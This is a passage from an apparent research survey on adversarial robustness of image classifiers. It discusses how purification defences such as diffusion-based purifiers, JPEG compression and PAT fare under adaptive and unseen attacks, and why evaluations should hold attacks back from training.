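- *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes a purifier on L∞ noise and reports 65.11% under L1 noise and 73.57% under L2 noise on CIFAR-10. These are good scores, but they are for other kinds of noise, where robustness usually carries over best.
- *MAPE* (2026) tests its defence on transferred images. Some of its "unforeseen" cases differ in the network the attacker used to make the images, rather than in the kind of change.
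- *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) includes AdvDiff, a diffusion attack. For its white-box test on ImageNet, it computes gradients through a substitute for the real purifier, which can make an attack weaker.

The figures for these three defences come from the teams that built them. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), Yagoda and colleagues train a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. Their threat model covers only L2 and L∞ noise. Huang and colleagues independently tested this defence, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when they averaged the gradient over many noise draws.

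Simpler ways of cleaning images also work less well against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read screenshots of web shops. JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did.

### Attacks held back from training

Adding a semantic attack to adversarial training exposes the classifier to more kinds of change, but the training loss still doesn't cover changes outside that larger set. A high score on the added attack shows that the training worked. Finding out whether the robustness extends further requires testing with attacks that were not used in training.

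Kaufmann and colleagues don't let developers use the eight test attacks, and provide eleven others for tuning, including blur, fog and whirlpools. A model may still have trained on something like a test attack, because attacks with different names may make similar changes. Elastic, one of the eight, is adapted from StAdv, so a developer could train on StAdv and still follow the rule. Part of PixMix's gain may come from a similar overlap, because it blends other pictures into photographs, and the test attacks Wood and Kaleidoscope overlay patterns on them.

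Under Dai and colleagues' stricter definition, the test must allow every change used in training and more. This rules out tests that are easier than the training, but the test may still add only a little, or add changes similar to those in training. A useful further check would be to leave one family of changes out of training at a time, such as all warping or all recolouring, and test on that family.

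The best evidence comes from attacks that other researchers design after a defence is finished. PAT has been tested this way twice. It did slightly better than L2 training on the suite by Kaufmann and colleagues. Under the five semantic changes of Hsiung and colleagues, however, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PAT was 17.5% accurate, compared with 21.3% for the Mądry network, and adding L∞ noise reduced the PAT network's accuracy to 2.5%. A large shift in hue is easy to see, so it is probably far outside the perceptual limit used in PAT training.
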